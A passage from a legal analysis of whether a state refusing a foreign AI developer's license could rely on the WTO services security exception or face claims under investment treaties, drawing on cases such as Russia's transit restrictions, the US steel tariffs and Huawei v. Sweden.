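If A cannot show that refusing F was necessary for safety or public order, it may still have a defense under the security exception, Article XIV bis of GATS. This defense would be easier in some ways, because A would not have to rule out milder measures and the article does not forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries. But it applies only in a few listed circumstances, and none of them obviously fits an AI license.

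### The text for goods and for services

Article XIV bis closely follows Article XXI of GATT, the 1947 security exception for goods. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) prints the two together. Both let a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to military supply or nuclear materials, or if the state takes it during a war or other emergency. A separate clause covers duties under the UN Charter.

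| Subject | Goods (GATT Article XXI) | Services (GATS Article XIV bis) |
|---|---|---|
| Military supply | Trade in arms and other implements of war, and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment | Services that directly or indirectly provision a military establishment |
| Nuclear materials | Fissionable materials and their sources | Fissionable and fusionable materials and their sources |
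| Emergency | Action taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations" | The same |
| United Nations | Action under UN Charter obligations to maintain international peace and security | The same |
| Notification | No duty in the article | A duty to inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services of the measure and of its end |

The services text has no separate clause on arms, so even if A persuaded a panel that F's model was a weapon, A would still have to show that F's service provisioned a military establishment. A must also inform the Council "to the fullest extent possible", so it could withhold its intelligence but would have to disclose the refusal.

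Both articles let a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. This would help A if it suspected that D's government controlled F but could not reveal the source of its suspicion. *Security exceptions under the GATS* (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020) points out that the words "nothing in this Agreement" make the services exception broad. Like the general exceptions, it can excuse a breach of any GATS duty.

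No panel has applied the services version of the security exception, but panels have interpreted the goods version and an almost identical article in TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property. The emergency clause has the same wording in all three treaties, so those rulings are the best guide to what A could expect.

### Russia's transit restrictions

*United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that for almost seventy years governments did not use multilateral dispute settlement to decide what the security exceptions meant, until a case between Ukraine and Russia. After a change of government in 2014, Ukraine chose closer economic ties with the European Union and stayed out of the Eurasian Economic Union, which Russia and its neighbors were forming. Relations between Ukraine and Russia collapsed, and by December 2016 the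 UN General Assembly recognized that the situation involved armed conflict.

Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia on their way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Trucks and trains from Ukraine had to detour through Belarus and pass control points with special seals and registration cards. Russia banned the transit of some goods altogether. It argued that the panel lost jurisdiction as soon as Russia invoked the security exception, and it did not try to show that the restrictions complied with GATT.

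The WTO panel in *Russia* (2019) disagreed, holding that a panel must decide for itself whether an emergency exists. It described an emergency in international relations as actual or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to military interests or interests in maintaining law and public order.

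Each state can generally define its own essential security interests, which the panel understood as protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. But it must do so in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain what it is protecting.

The next panel to consider a security exception arranged this reasoning in four steps:

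1. The panel decides whether there is a war or other emergency in international relations.
2. The panel decides whether the state acted during it.
3. The state describes its essential security interests clearly enough for the panel to compare them with the measure.
4. The panel checks that the measure is not so remote from the emergency that it could not plausibly protect those interests.

If the measure passes all four steps, the state itself decides whether the measure is necessary.

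Russia met the test, although it had said very little. To avoid disclosing information, its representative asked a "hypothetical question" about unrest, refugees and a neighbor's loss of control over its border. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was publicly known and close to war. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on April 26, 2019. Russia praised the outcome, even though the panel had rejected its main legal argument.

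### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

On June 5, 2017, Saudi Arabia broke off diplomatic, consular and economic relations with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A broadcaster called beoutQ then began pirating programs from beIN, a sports and entertainment company based in Qatar. Qatar complained at the WTO that Saudi Arabia had made it impossible for beIN to hire Saudi lawyers and had refused to prosecute beoutQ. Saudi Arabia relied on the security exception in TRIPS.

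The panel reported in June 2020, and Weiler and colleagues reprint its reasoning. It found that an emergency existed, although Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not at war. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar, other states in the region had done much the same, and the accusations concerned terrorism. The panel also accepted the statement that Saudi Arabia was protecting itself from "terrorism and extremism", although Qatar had called that statement too vague.

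The exception covered the measure that kept Saudi lawyers away from beIN, because that measure was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. The exception did not cover the refusal to prosecute beoutQ, because Saudi officials could have enforced the law without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy also harmed companies outside Qatar, and European football organizations had offered their own evidence.

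This ruling matters for A because a panel would test each of its measures separately. A real crisis with D might excuse the refusal of F's license, but it would not excuse every other restriction that A introduced at the same time.

WTO members never adopted the report. Saudi Arabia appealed it. Saudi Arabia and Qatar later restored relations, and in April 2022 Qatar ended the dispute and said it would not seek adoption.

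### American tariffs and labels

The United States lost five security cases in December 2022. Four were complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye about the first Trump administration's tariffs, generally 25 percent on imported steel and 10 percent on imported aluminum. The administration argued that massive imports threatened American security. It exempted some countries from the tariffs, including Australia and South Korea.

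The panels found that the tariffs broke American commitments, that the exemptions breached most-favored-nation treatment, and that no emergency in international relations excused either. In the Chinese case, the panel considered statements about the world's excess capacity to make metals from the G7 and from the chair of a ministerial meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (WTO, 2022). The statements expressed serious concern and called for cooperation, but the panel found that the evidence as a whole did not establish an emergency. According to Third World Network, an American official replied that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" how members respond to threats.

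The fifth case concerned a rule the United States introduced in 2020, after China tightened its control over Hong Kong. As metaljunction reported, the rule required imports from Hong Kong to carry labels saying they came from China. The blog post *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) says the United States relied on the emergency clause "somewhat begrudgingly", because no other clause was available. The panel looked for a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between the two sides and did not find one.

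The United States appealed all five rulings in January 2023, according to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*. Members cannot adopt the rulings because the WTO's appeals system is blocked. Of the seven reports, only the Russian one has been adopted. An unadopted report has no formal legal status, but a later panel may still follow reasoning it finds persuasive.

No later panel appears to have decided whether a security exception excused a measure. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* discusses a related ruling from August 2023, on tariffs that China imposed in response to American ones. China argued in its defense that the American tariffs were really safeguards (temporary protection against a surge of imports), not security measures.

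### Whether a state can judge for itself

The United States has long argued that the exception is entirely self-judging. Its textual argument depends on the words "which it considers", which could apply only to whether a measure is necessary, or also to what counts as an essential security interest, or even to whether one of the listed circumstances exists. In the steel dispute, USTR argued for the widest reading, under which a state may act if it considers that there is an emergency. The panel in the Russian case accepted that the grammar allows this reading.

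That panel rejected the widest reading mainly because the list of circumstances could hardly serve its purpose of limiting a state's discretion if each state decided for itself whether those circumstances existed. The panel added that wars and emergencies are facts that an outsider can check. This reasoning is strong but not conclusive, because a list can still guide a government that acts in good faith, even if no tribunal reviews what it does.

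The negotiating history mostly supports review. Before the American delegation proposed its text in July 1947, some of its members worried that other countries would abuse an exception that nobody could review. They won a vote on the question, and the American proposal left states free to judge only whether a measure was necessary. Later that month, the Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency in international relations" was. An American delegate said the drafters mainly had in mind the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it had to control imports and exports because of the fighting in Europe. The American delegate warned that an exception for all "security interests" would "permit anything under the sun", but said that no one could deny a state at war the right to decide what its security interests were.

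Early practice gives some support to the American position. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export restrictions, and the other GATT members rejected the complaint. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, finds early support for treating the exception as a powerful way to avoid ordinary trade duties. The United States says that every member whose security measures drew a complaint before 2019 shared its view, but the panel in the Russian case reviewed the same record and found no common understanding.

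The United States also argues from sovereignty. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) describes protecting essential security as an inherent right that states did not give up when they joined the WTO. But states can agree to limit how they use a right, and the dispute is about whether they did. The European Union told other members in 2019 that full self-judgment had no basis in the WTO agreements. Australia welcomed review by panels but wanted them to defer to a state's view of what it needs.

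Newer trade agreements provide evidence for both sides. The USMCA's security exception does not list the circumstances in which it applies, and it covers any measure that a party considers necessary for its essential security. The United States cites bilateral and regional agreements as proof that governments, not adjudicators, should decide such matters. But a panel could conclude the opposite, because states that wanted to remove the limits did so in other agreements and have left the WTO text unchanged.

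The steel cases give some support to the American claim that litigation over security is futile, since the United States rejected the rulings at once. The beoutQ dispute also ended through diplomacy. But whether governments obey a ruling doesn't determine what the treaty means. A should expect a panel to examine whether there is an emergency, and to defer much more to A on how it responds.

### The American proposals and compensation

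When it appealed in 2023, the Biden administration said it would seek an authoritative interpretation of the exception. WTO members can adopt one by a three-quarters majority but may not use it to amend a treaty indirectly. In a December 2024 paper, the administration proposed that panels not review security measures, but that injured countries be able to bring non-violation claims. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, a post on a trade law blog, quotes the administration's argument that this would allow "rebalancing" without questioning a state's judgment about its own security.

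In a non-violation claim, a country argues that a measure, even if lawful, has taken away a benefit the country could reasonably have expected. For services, the WTO allows such claims only over specific commitments. If D succeeded, it would be entitled to a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", which A might provide by opening other service sectors or by changing or withdrawing the measure. If the two sides could not agree, D could seek permission to suspend trade benefits it gives A.

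D could respond with a non-violation claim without proving that A's fears were unfounded. But if A had made no commitment on online computer services, D would have no claim over F's online sales, even if A licensed developers from every other country. D would also have to show that it could reasonably have expected continued access for a service that hardly existed when A wrote its schedule.

In a short statement in December 2025, the Trump administration said that every country has a sovereign right to protect its essential security. Its March 2026 paper proposed an interpretation under which each state would decide whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed, and a panel would only record that the state had invoked the exception. Unlike the 2024 paper, the 2026 proposal does not mention non-violation claims, and the blog post raises the question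 of whether the administration still regards them as the proper remedy. If it does not, and members adopt its interpretation, D might have no remedy at the WTO.

Trade ministers met later in March 2026 in Yaoundé, Cameroon, but did not adopt the proposal or even agree on a plan for further reform talks. The Centre for European Reform (2026) reports that the United States refused to endorse the reform text after negotiations on e-commerce broke down, and that the links between trade, security and technology barely featured in the discussions. In a statement published by the WTO, the chair recommended that members continue to work on the draft. The talks have since returned to Geneva, but without the political mandate that a ministerial declaration would have given them, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

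### Whether dangerous AI is an emergency

A is most likely to qualify for the exception under the emergency clause, but that clause does not cover every danger. The emergency must be "in international relations", which the panel in the Russian case understood as political interaction mainly between states. A would struggle to meet this condition if advanced models threatened every country equally and no government was hostile.

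A could point to other parts of the same definition, which includes "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state" and protects interests that include public order. The panel also counted fighting between a government and private armed groups as war, so an emergency does not have to begin with a hostile government. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals and power grids across a region, A could argue that the resulting instability was an emergency even if no state had ordered the attack.

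The steel cases make this argument harder to win before a disaster has happened. Governments had agreed that excess capacity was a serious international problem, but the panels still found no emergency. A would face a similar difficulty if it relied on summit declarations about the risks of AI. Its case would be stronger in one respect, because a model that helps attackers disable a power grid threatens lives and public order more directly than cheap steel does. But A would still have to show how the danger had affected relations between states.

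Some regional agreements have broader security exceptions. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an agreement among 15 Asian and Pacific countries, covers action in a "national emergency", which need not be international. It also covers the protection of critical public infrastructure, such as power and communications networks, including privately owned networks. This would help A if it feared AI-assisted attacks on its grid. But the exception would protect A only against claims under RCEP. D could still bring a claim at the WTO, where the narrower text applies.

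The absence of such a clause from GATS also weakens any argument that AI fits the list by analogy. A might compare advanced models to nuclear weapons, but the nuclear clause covers only measures relating to nuclear materials. It might support restricting a model designed to help produce those materials, but it would not support requiring a license for all large models. The UN Charter clause would help only if the Charter obliged A to act, for example because of a binding Security Council resolution on AI.

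### Military supply and dual-use models

A large AI model is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. An army could use F's model to plan operations, and a hospital could use it to summarize patient records. If the military clause covered everything an army might find useful, it would cover almost every large model, and A would not need to prove an emergency.

The clause covers only services supplied "for the purpose of" provisioning a military establishment. F's sales to hospitals and schools do not have that purpose, even if an army could buy the same service. The word "indirectly" extends the clause to suppliers further from the army, such as a developer that sells to a defense contractor, but some connection to military supply must remain. The clause also uses the phrase "relating to", for which the panel in the Russian case cited an earlier requirement of a "close and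 genuine relationship of ends and means". A license for every model above a computing threshold is too broad to meet that test easily.

The clause also fits some parts of the refusal better than others. It refers to "a military establishment", which could include D's army as well as A's. If F planned to train a model for D's army in its data center in A, refusing permission for that training would directly hinder the supply of a foreign military. Stopping F's online sales to customers in A would not, because F could still serve D's army from D. To justify stopping those sales, A would have to argue that revenue from its market paid for F's military work, which is a much weaker connection.

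No panel has ruled on the military clause. In November 2024, *Security Exceptions Redux* noted that every WTO dispute over the goods exception had relied on the emergency clause. The case most likely to test the military clause is China's December 2022 complaint about American restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The complaint also invokes GATS because the restrictions cover related services. Jaffe reports that the complaint had not reached a panel and describes the legality of the restrictions under GATT as "a surprisingly close call".

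The United States says it controls exports that could help foreign militaries. Some of its rules name particular military users, while others apply to companies because they or their parent companies are headquartered in China. China replies that the restrictions cover civilian products and are meant to preserve America's technological lead. It also says that applicants exporting to other countries get a presumption of approval that those exporting to China do not.

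A would have a similar argument with D if it refused F over suspected state control. But an export control keeps a product away from a foreign army, whereas A's refusal would mainly keep a foreign product out of A's own market. Even if the United States won its case under the military clause, A could rely on the ruling mainly for the training in its data center.

### The three grounds under the security exception

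A probably would not need the security exception to justify a refusal based on the failed audit. If every developer takes the same audit, A has probably not breached its duties. Even if it has, the exceptions for health and public order fit the audit's purpose better. The audit would be hard to describe as a response to an emergency, even if A said it protects models from theft by foreign spies, because it applies to developers from friendly countries too, and in peacetime as well as in a crisis. Invoking security for a routine safety test could also make D suspect that A had another motive.

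A has a weak claim to the exception if it refuses F because D has not joined the agreement. Staying out of a treaty is normally a political difference, and the panel in the Russian case said that political differences alone are not an emergency. Although Russia's restrictions followed Ukraine's decision to stay out of an economic union, Russia won because relations between the two countries had deteriorated into armed conflict. If D were also threatening A with AI-assisted attacks, A could rely on the threats, and D's absence from the agreement would add little to A's case.

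A refusal based on suspected control by D's government has the strongest claim to the security exception. The danger comes from another state, and panels treat protecting the population from external threats as a core part of essential security. Suppose D's hackers had disabled power stations in A, and A had expelled D's ambassador and moved troops to the border. A could plausibly fear that D would order F to collect what customers typed, weaken the model's safeguards or cut off the service. Unlike the general exceptions, the security exception would not require A to prove that inspectors or independent directors would be inadequate. It also does not require equal treatment, so A could still license a developer controlled by a friendly government.

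Without such a crisis, the same suspicion would probably not justify a refusal. Many states distrust each other's technology companies but still trade and maintain embassies. The labeling case suggests that even a serious political quarrel is not an emergency if much of the relationship continues. A's defense therefore depends more on relations between A and D than on who controls F.

Secrecy also makes the exception harder to invoke. A may withhold its intelligence, but if the crisis is not obvious, a panel will expect a fuller explanation of the interests at stake. Russia did not have to explain much because the conflict was publicly known. If A relied mostly on secret reports about F, it would have to explain the general threat from D and show publicly why a developer under D's control would make that threat worse.

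A would also have to act in good faith. Its ministers' promises to help domestic developers would weaken its case, as they would under the general exceptions, because D could argue that A had relabeled a commercial aim as a security interest.

### Permanent licensing and temporary emergencies

The emergency clause covers only action that a state takes during an emergency, which usually begins unexpectedly and calls for urgent action. A licensing system is meant to operate for decades, including when there is no emergency. The American delegate in 1947 described the clause's limitation as primarily one of time. The services agreement's version of the exception also requires members to report when a security measure ends, which suggests that its drafters expected such measures to be temporary.

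An emergency can last for years. The panel in the Saudi case found that the emergency with Qatar had continued from June 2017 until its report three years later, and it accepted that a measure could continue throughout. But neither that panel nor the one in the Russian case had to decide how long a state may keep a security measure after relations improve. If A and D settled their quarrel and A still refused to consider a new application from F, D would have a strong argument that the exception no longer applied.

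A would do better to defend the refusal, rather than the whole licensing system, as a security measure. It could defend the ordinary system under the general exceptions and adopt a separate power to refuse or suspend licenses for developers that a hostile state controls. A could use that power when a crisis began, notify the Council for Trade in Services, and review each decision as relations changed. This would make it easier to connect A's refusal of F to a real emergency, though a general fear of AI would still not qualify as one.

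## What a refused developer could claim under an investment treaty

F can bring a claim under the investment treaty between A and D without D's help. But a tribunal will hear the claim only if F has an investment in A, and will normally compensate F only for what the refusal cost that investment. A half-empty data center may therefore support a much larger claim than F's online sales, even if those sales are the largest part of its business in A.

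### Whether F has an investment

Most investment treaties cover every kind of asset and list examples. The 1982 treaty between China and Sweden, for instance, lists property, shares, rights to money, intellectual property and business concessions. F's data center and shares in the subsidiary clearly qualify. If A and D both belong to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers such cases, F could sue there. The ICSID Convention also requires an investment but does not define one. Many tribunals look for a contribution of money or assets, some duration and some risk, and a data center involves all three.

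F's online sales from D are much harder to bring under the treaty. F could argue that its customers' subscriptions are rights to money, but tribunals generally distinguish between investing in a country and selling to it from abroad. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian company that made generic drugs in Canada argued that its applications for American regulatory approval were valuable property. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2013, holding that Apotex was an exporter, not an investor. By the same reasoning, a license application that F files from D to support its online sales is not an investment in A.

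The amount of money at stake could therefore depend on how F has organized its business. If the subsidiary sells access to models that run in A, the lost sales reduce the subsidiary's value and F can claim for them. If F signs the contracts in D and serves customers from computers there, A will argue that the same loss falls outside the treaty.

### Newcomers and established firms

Most investment treaties protect only investments that the host state has already admitted under its own law. A developer from D that has drawn up plans for a data center in A but built nothing usually has no claim if A refuses it a license. Even spending a lot on preparation may not help. In *Mihaly v. Sri Lanka* (2002), an American company had spent money preparing a power station project but never got a final contract, and the tribunal did not accept that spending as an investment.

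Other treaties, especially those of the United States, Canada and Japan, extend national treatment to investors seeking to enter. Under the CPTPP, a party may not discriminate against another party's investors when they establish or expand a business, unless it has reserved the right to do so. But an investor that A wrongly kept out could recover only the losses it suffered in trying to invest, not the profits it hoped to make. The USMCA also grants national treatment on entry, but its arbitration rules do not let investors bring national treatment claims over establishing or acquiring an investment.

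| F's situation | Treaty that protects only admitted investments | Treaty with entry rights |
|---|---|---|
| F owns nothing in A and A refuses its first license | Usually no claim | Claim for discrimination, often with limited damages |
| F owns a data center and A refuses a license for larger models | Claim for harm to the data center and subsidiary | The same, plus a possible claim over the blocked expansion |
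| F had a license and A withdraws it | F's strongest position | F's strongest position |
| F only sells online from D | Usually no claim | Usually no claim |

In the worked case, F is in the second row. A could say that it took nothing from F, because F never had permission to train models above the threshold. F would reply that its data center lawfully trained large models before A introduced the license. If that is true, the refusal is close to a withdrawal. If F built the data center after A announced the licensing system, A's argument is much stronger.

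### National treatment

Many investment treaties require national treatment only between foreign and domestic investors in "like circumstances". F would compare itself with licensed domestic developers, as D would at the WTO, but A can raise its reasons for the refusal earlier in the analysis. Investment tribunals often consider regulatory concerns when deciding whether two companies are in like circumstances, whereas under GATS those concerns belong mainly under the exceptions.

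*Pope & Talbot v. Canada* (2001), a dispute over export quotas for lumber, is a common starting point. The tribunal presumed a breach if Canada treated a foreign company worse than a domestic one in the same business. Canada could rebut this by showing that the difference was reasonably connected to a rational policy that did not itself favor domestic firms. This approach helps A, since many older investment treaties have no general exceptions for health or public order. A developer that guards its models well is arguably in different circumstances from one that doesn't, even if they compete for the same customers.

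### Fair and equitable treatment

A state can treat every applicant equally and still breach its duty of fair and equitable treatment. Tribunals have found a breach where a state acted arbitrarily, followed unfair procedures, or went back on assurances that the investor had relied on.

Lawyers call this the protection of legitimate expectations. Some tribunals have protected a general expectation of stable rules, but many now require a specific assurance. If A's investment ministry had promised F in writing that it could train models of any size in its new data center, F would have a good argument. A speech welcoming AI companies would not be enough. F can rely only on promises A had made by the time F invested.

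The duty to follow a fair procedure would require A to tell F what F had done wrong, let it respond, and judge it by criteria it could have known about. In *Bilcon v. Canada*, American investors wanted to build a quarry and marine terminal in Nova Scotia, and officials had encouraged them. A review panel then advised against the project because it conflicted with "community core values", a criterion of which the investors had no fair notice. In 2015 a majority of the tribunal found that Canada had breached both the minimum standard of treatment and national treatment. The investors sought more than $400 million but received $7 million, because they could not show that a proper review would have approved the quarry. F could have the same difficulty proving that it would have passed a fair audit.

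Some treaties, including the USMCA, guarantee only the minimum standard of treatment that customary international law requires for all foreigners. Under those treaties, F would probably have to prove more serious misconduct.

### Indirect expropriation and *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*

A regulation that destroys most of an investment's value can count as expropriation even if the state seizes nothing. Tribunals call this indirect expropriation. They mainly consider how much value or control the investor has lost, and often also the state's purpose and what the investor could reasonably have expected.

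In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), Mexico's environmental agency refused to renew the annual license for a hazardous waste landfill that a Spanish company had bought. The company had broken some rules, but the tribunal found the violations minor and thought the agency had acted mainly because of local opposition. The landfill had no other use, so it lost all its economic value. The tribunal ruled that the refusal was an expropriation and awarded the company about $5.5 million.

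F would have more trouble showing such a complete loss. It could still use its data center to train smaller models, run models that need no license, or rent out the computers. If these uses brought in nearly as much money, the tribunal would reject the expropriation claim without considering A's reasons. The claim would be stronger if F had built the data center specifically for huge training runs and no one else wanted to use it.

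The other obstacle is that states do not normally have to compensate companies for the effects of good-faith public regulation. Uruguay relied on this rule when the cigarette company Philip Morris challenged two anti-smoking measures under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. One allowed only a single version of each cigarette brand, because smokers might think that Marlboro Gold, for example, was safer than Marlboro Red. The other enlarged health warnings from 50 to 80 percent of the front and back of each pack. Philip Morris stopped selling seven of its 13 versions and claimed about $22 million.

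Philip Morris lost its case against Uruguay in July 2016. The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because the company's business in Uruguay kept most of its value, and because the tobacco-control measures were a valid use of the state's power to protect public health. A valid measure had to be in good faith, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The tribunal also found that a cigarette company could only have expected stricter regulation over time, given how widely governments had recognized the harm from smoking.

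One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented on the single-version rule, which he considered arbitrary because Uruguay had adopted it with little study and no other country had done the same. The majority replied that Uruguay did not have to prove in advance that the rule would work, as long as it was a reasonable response to a real problem. This reasoning would help A defend a safety audit that is still experimental. But the science on smoking was much more settled than the science of auditing AI developers. Uruguay's rules also applied to every cigarette company, so A could not rely on the ruling as easily if it excluded only companies from certain countries.

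Several newer treaties include the rule in their text. Under the CPTPP, non-discriminatory regulation for legitimate aims such as health and safety is not an indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances".

### *Huawei v. Sweden*

The real case closest to F's involves Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the frequencies for Sweden's 5G mobile network. An amendment that took effect in January 2020 required PTS, the Swedish telecommunications regulator, to consider national security when licensing operators and to consult the Security Police and the armed forces.

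On October 20, 2020, PTS approved four operators for the auction on the condition that they not install products from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese company, in central parts of the new network. If they used existing equipment for the new services, they had to remove Huawei and ZTE products from those parts by January 1, 2025. The auction took place in January 2021, and the licenses run until the end of 2045.

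Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) describes its exclusion as a sudden change. In May 2020, PTS announced that the security authorities had not excluded any suppliers "at present". According to one operator, the authorities said again on September 3 that their assessment had not changed. Twenty-seven days later, they recommended excluding Huawei. The operators had four days to comment on the security reports. Huawei says it did not receive the reports at the time and had no chance to respond before the decision. This is only Huawei's account, and the words "at present" make the May announcement a weak assurance.

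Huawei also challenged the decision in the Swedish courts. A Stockholm court suspended it in November 2020, but a higher court lifted the suspension in December. Huawei lost the case in 2021, and AFP's *Huawei loses Swedish appeal over 5G ban* (2022) reports that an appeal court agreed the company's products could harm Swedish security.

By then Huawei had started an arbitration at ICSID under the China–Sweden treaty, which the two countries had amended in 2004. It made three claims:

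- **National treatment.** The decision favored Swedish companies, mainly Huawei's competitor Ericsson.
- **Fair and equitable treatment.** The decision was arbitrary, discriminatory, disproportionate and opaque, went against Huawei's legitimate expectations and denied it due process.
- **Expropriation.** Sweden destroyed the value of Huawei's investment without compensation.

Huawei estimated its lost revenue from 2021 to 2025 at 5.2 billion Swedish kronor, about €520 million at the time, and said it would calculate its full damages later. Even if Huawei won completely, it might not receive that sum, because lost revenue is not the same as lost profit.

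Sweden asked the tribunal to decide two objections before hearing the rest of the case. First, it argued that the treaty did not protect Chinese investors who held their assets indirectly, and Huawei owned its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company. Second, it argued that Huawei had not proved any right to take part in the 5G network. Sweden doubted that Huawei's contracts with operators guaranteed the use of its products, since the operators needed licenses from the state. It added that Huawei had not shown that the Chinese government had authorized a 5G investment, which Sweden said the treaty required.

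In March 2023 the tribunal refused to split the case (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 3*, 2023). The text of the treaty did not appear to require a particular ownership structure. The second objection depended on Swedish regulation, the contracts and the ban itself, which the tribunal would have to examine anyway. Huawei was also claiming for harm to its 4G and fixed-line business and its exclusion from future 6G and 7G networks, so a ruling on 5G rights might not end the case. A Chinese agency had authorized Huawei's Swedish business in 2004 for 3G and wireless technologies more broadly, which seemed to include 5G. The tribunal did not make a final ruling on Sweden's objections.

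A's best argument against F would be the second objection, that F, like Huawei, is claiming a right to a future market it never had permission to enter. Huawei relied on contracts, and the tribunal later ordered it to produce several of them in full, including, according to ICSID (2023), one with the operator Hi3G that was "awarded but not signed". F should keep proof of what its subsidiary had agreed to supply before A refused the license, because signed contracts are better evidence than a business plan.

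The two sides also disagreed about whether the ban was proportionate. Huawei argued that the ban went against the EU's recommended measures for 5G security, while Sweden said it was consistent with them. At the European Commission's request, the tribunal let it submit up to 20 pages on the EU rules. But ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024) barred the Commission from arguing about how much freedom EU law gave Sweden to define its own security, because the tribunal had to decide how far to defer to Sweden under the treaty and other international law. A tribunal hearing F's case might similarly accept a submission from the body that runs the AI agreement, without letting the agreement settle how far to defer to A.

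The hearing took place in London from November 25 to December 5, 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set a June 2025 deadline for the last arguments about costs. *Sweden*, a list of investment cases from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, shows the case as pending, and no award appears to be public.

Du (2022), in *Huawei Strikes Back*, predicted that Huawei would face an "uphill battle" because of how earlier tribunals had treated national security decisions. Du also notes that tribunals have read the same treaty provisions differently, so the outcome of Huawei's claim would not settle F's. F would have a better argument than Huawei that it was owed a hearing, because F would be the license applicant, whereas Huawei was a supplier that a regulator excluded through conditions on other companies' licenses.

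### Danish compensation for removing Huawei equipment

A Danish court has awarded compensation for a similar ban, though under Danish law and to a Danish company, TDC NET, which operates much of the country's telecommunications infrastructure. In 2023 Denmark's Centre for Cybersecurity ordered TDC NET to remove all Huawei equipment from a system that increases the capacity of its fiber network. Huawei had supplied the system since 2011, and the two companies had signed a new agreement in 2020.

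On June 24, 2026, the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen ruled that the order was lawful but was still an expropriation. The court reasoned that TDC NET had built the network in good faith, that the ban in practice forced it to replace the whole system, and that the order targeted this one company and "went beyond ordinary regulation" (Xu, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, 2026). It awarded TDC NET 80 million kroner (about $12 million). The company had asked for 195 million, but the court found its calculation too uncertain (Jyllands-Posten, *Staten skal betale 80 millioner i erstatning til TDC*, 2026). The state had argued that TDC NET chose to extend its agreement with Huawei.

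The judgment is not final. B.T.'s *Staten fortsætter opgør mod TDC i Højesteret* (2026) reported on July 8 that the state had appealed the expropriation question to the Supreme Court.

The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* held that a valid public health measure was not an expropriation, so Uruguay owed nothing, while the Danish court accepted the security order but still awarded compensation. The difference comes partly from the law each applied. TDC NET relied on the Danish Constitution, and the 2021 act behind the order, published by Retsinformation, Denmark's legal database, requires full compensation when a ban amounts to expropriation. The facts also differed, since Uruguay regulated a whole industry and Denmark singled out one company's network.

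F could not rely on the Danish judgment as a precedent, but could use its reasoning to argue that a refusal aimed at one established company is more than ordinary regulation. This argument would be strongest if A had withdrawn a license and left F with equipment it could no longer use. TDC NET had to replace a working system, whereas A might only be stopping F from using its system for larger models.

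### Borrowing better terms from another treaty

The treaty between A and D might lack a promise that F needs. Huawei had this problem because the China–Sweden treaty has no express national treatment clause. The treaty does have a most-favored-nation clause, so Huawei argued that Sweden owed it the national treatment that Sweden had promised Hong Kong investors in a 1994 treaty. If A has promised national treatment to investors from another country, F could make the same argument.

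Tribunals broadly accept that investors can use a most-favoured-nation clause to borrow standards of protection from another treaty, depending on the clause. They disagree about whether an investor can also borrow the right to arbitrate. Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different* contrasts two ICSID decisions on this question. In *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005), the tribunal required a clause that left no doubt that the states intended to allow it. In *Garanti Koza v. Turkmenistan* (2013), the tribunal allowed a British investor to rely on Turkmenistan's consent to ICSID arbitration in another treaty.

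The Swedish Supreme Court took a fairly broad view on June 26, 2026. Zaza Okuashvili, a citizen of both the United Kingdom and Georgia, had brought a claim against Georgia over its treatment of Okuashvili's company. The treaty between the United Kingdom and Georgia provided for arbitration at ICSID, which doesn't hear claims against a state by its own citizens. Okuashvili instead went to the arbitration institute of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce (SCC), an option under Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg. A majority of the arbitrators accepted the case, but a Swedish appeal court disagreed.

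The Swedish Supreme Court found that the most-favored-nation clause could provide the basis for arbitration in Stockholm. The court relied primarily on the clause's wording, according to its *An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent*. The wording was unusually clear because it expressly covered a range of articles that included the one on arbitration. The court also held that the treaty an investor borrows from must be objectively more favorable as a whole, whatever that investor would prefer, and that an investor who borrows its arbitration rules must accept the burdensome ones too. It found Georgia's other treaty more favorable because it offered a choice of arbitration institutions. The appeal court still has to decide whether the claim meets that treaty's conditions.

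Wolters Kluwer cautions that a vaguer clause could have led to a different result. The ruling matters most for arbitrations in Sweden, and it does not bind the ICSID tribunal in Huawei's case. Some newer treaties prevent the problem, including the CPTPP, whose most-favored-nation clause does not cover dispute settlement.

A most-favored-nation clause normally helps only investors and investments that the treaty containing it already covers. F could therefore borrow a better standard from another treaty for its data center, but it probably could not borrow a wider definition of investment to cover its online sales. A newcomer could borrow entry rights only if the clause in its own treaty applied to entry.

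F might instead transfer its data center to a subsidiary in a country with a better treaty, but it would have to do so before it could foresee the dispute. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company before challenging Australia's plain packaging law. A tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company reorganized.

### The claims against each ground

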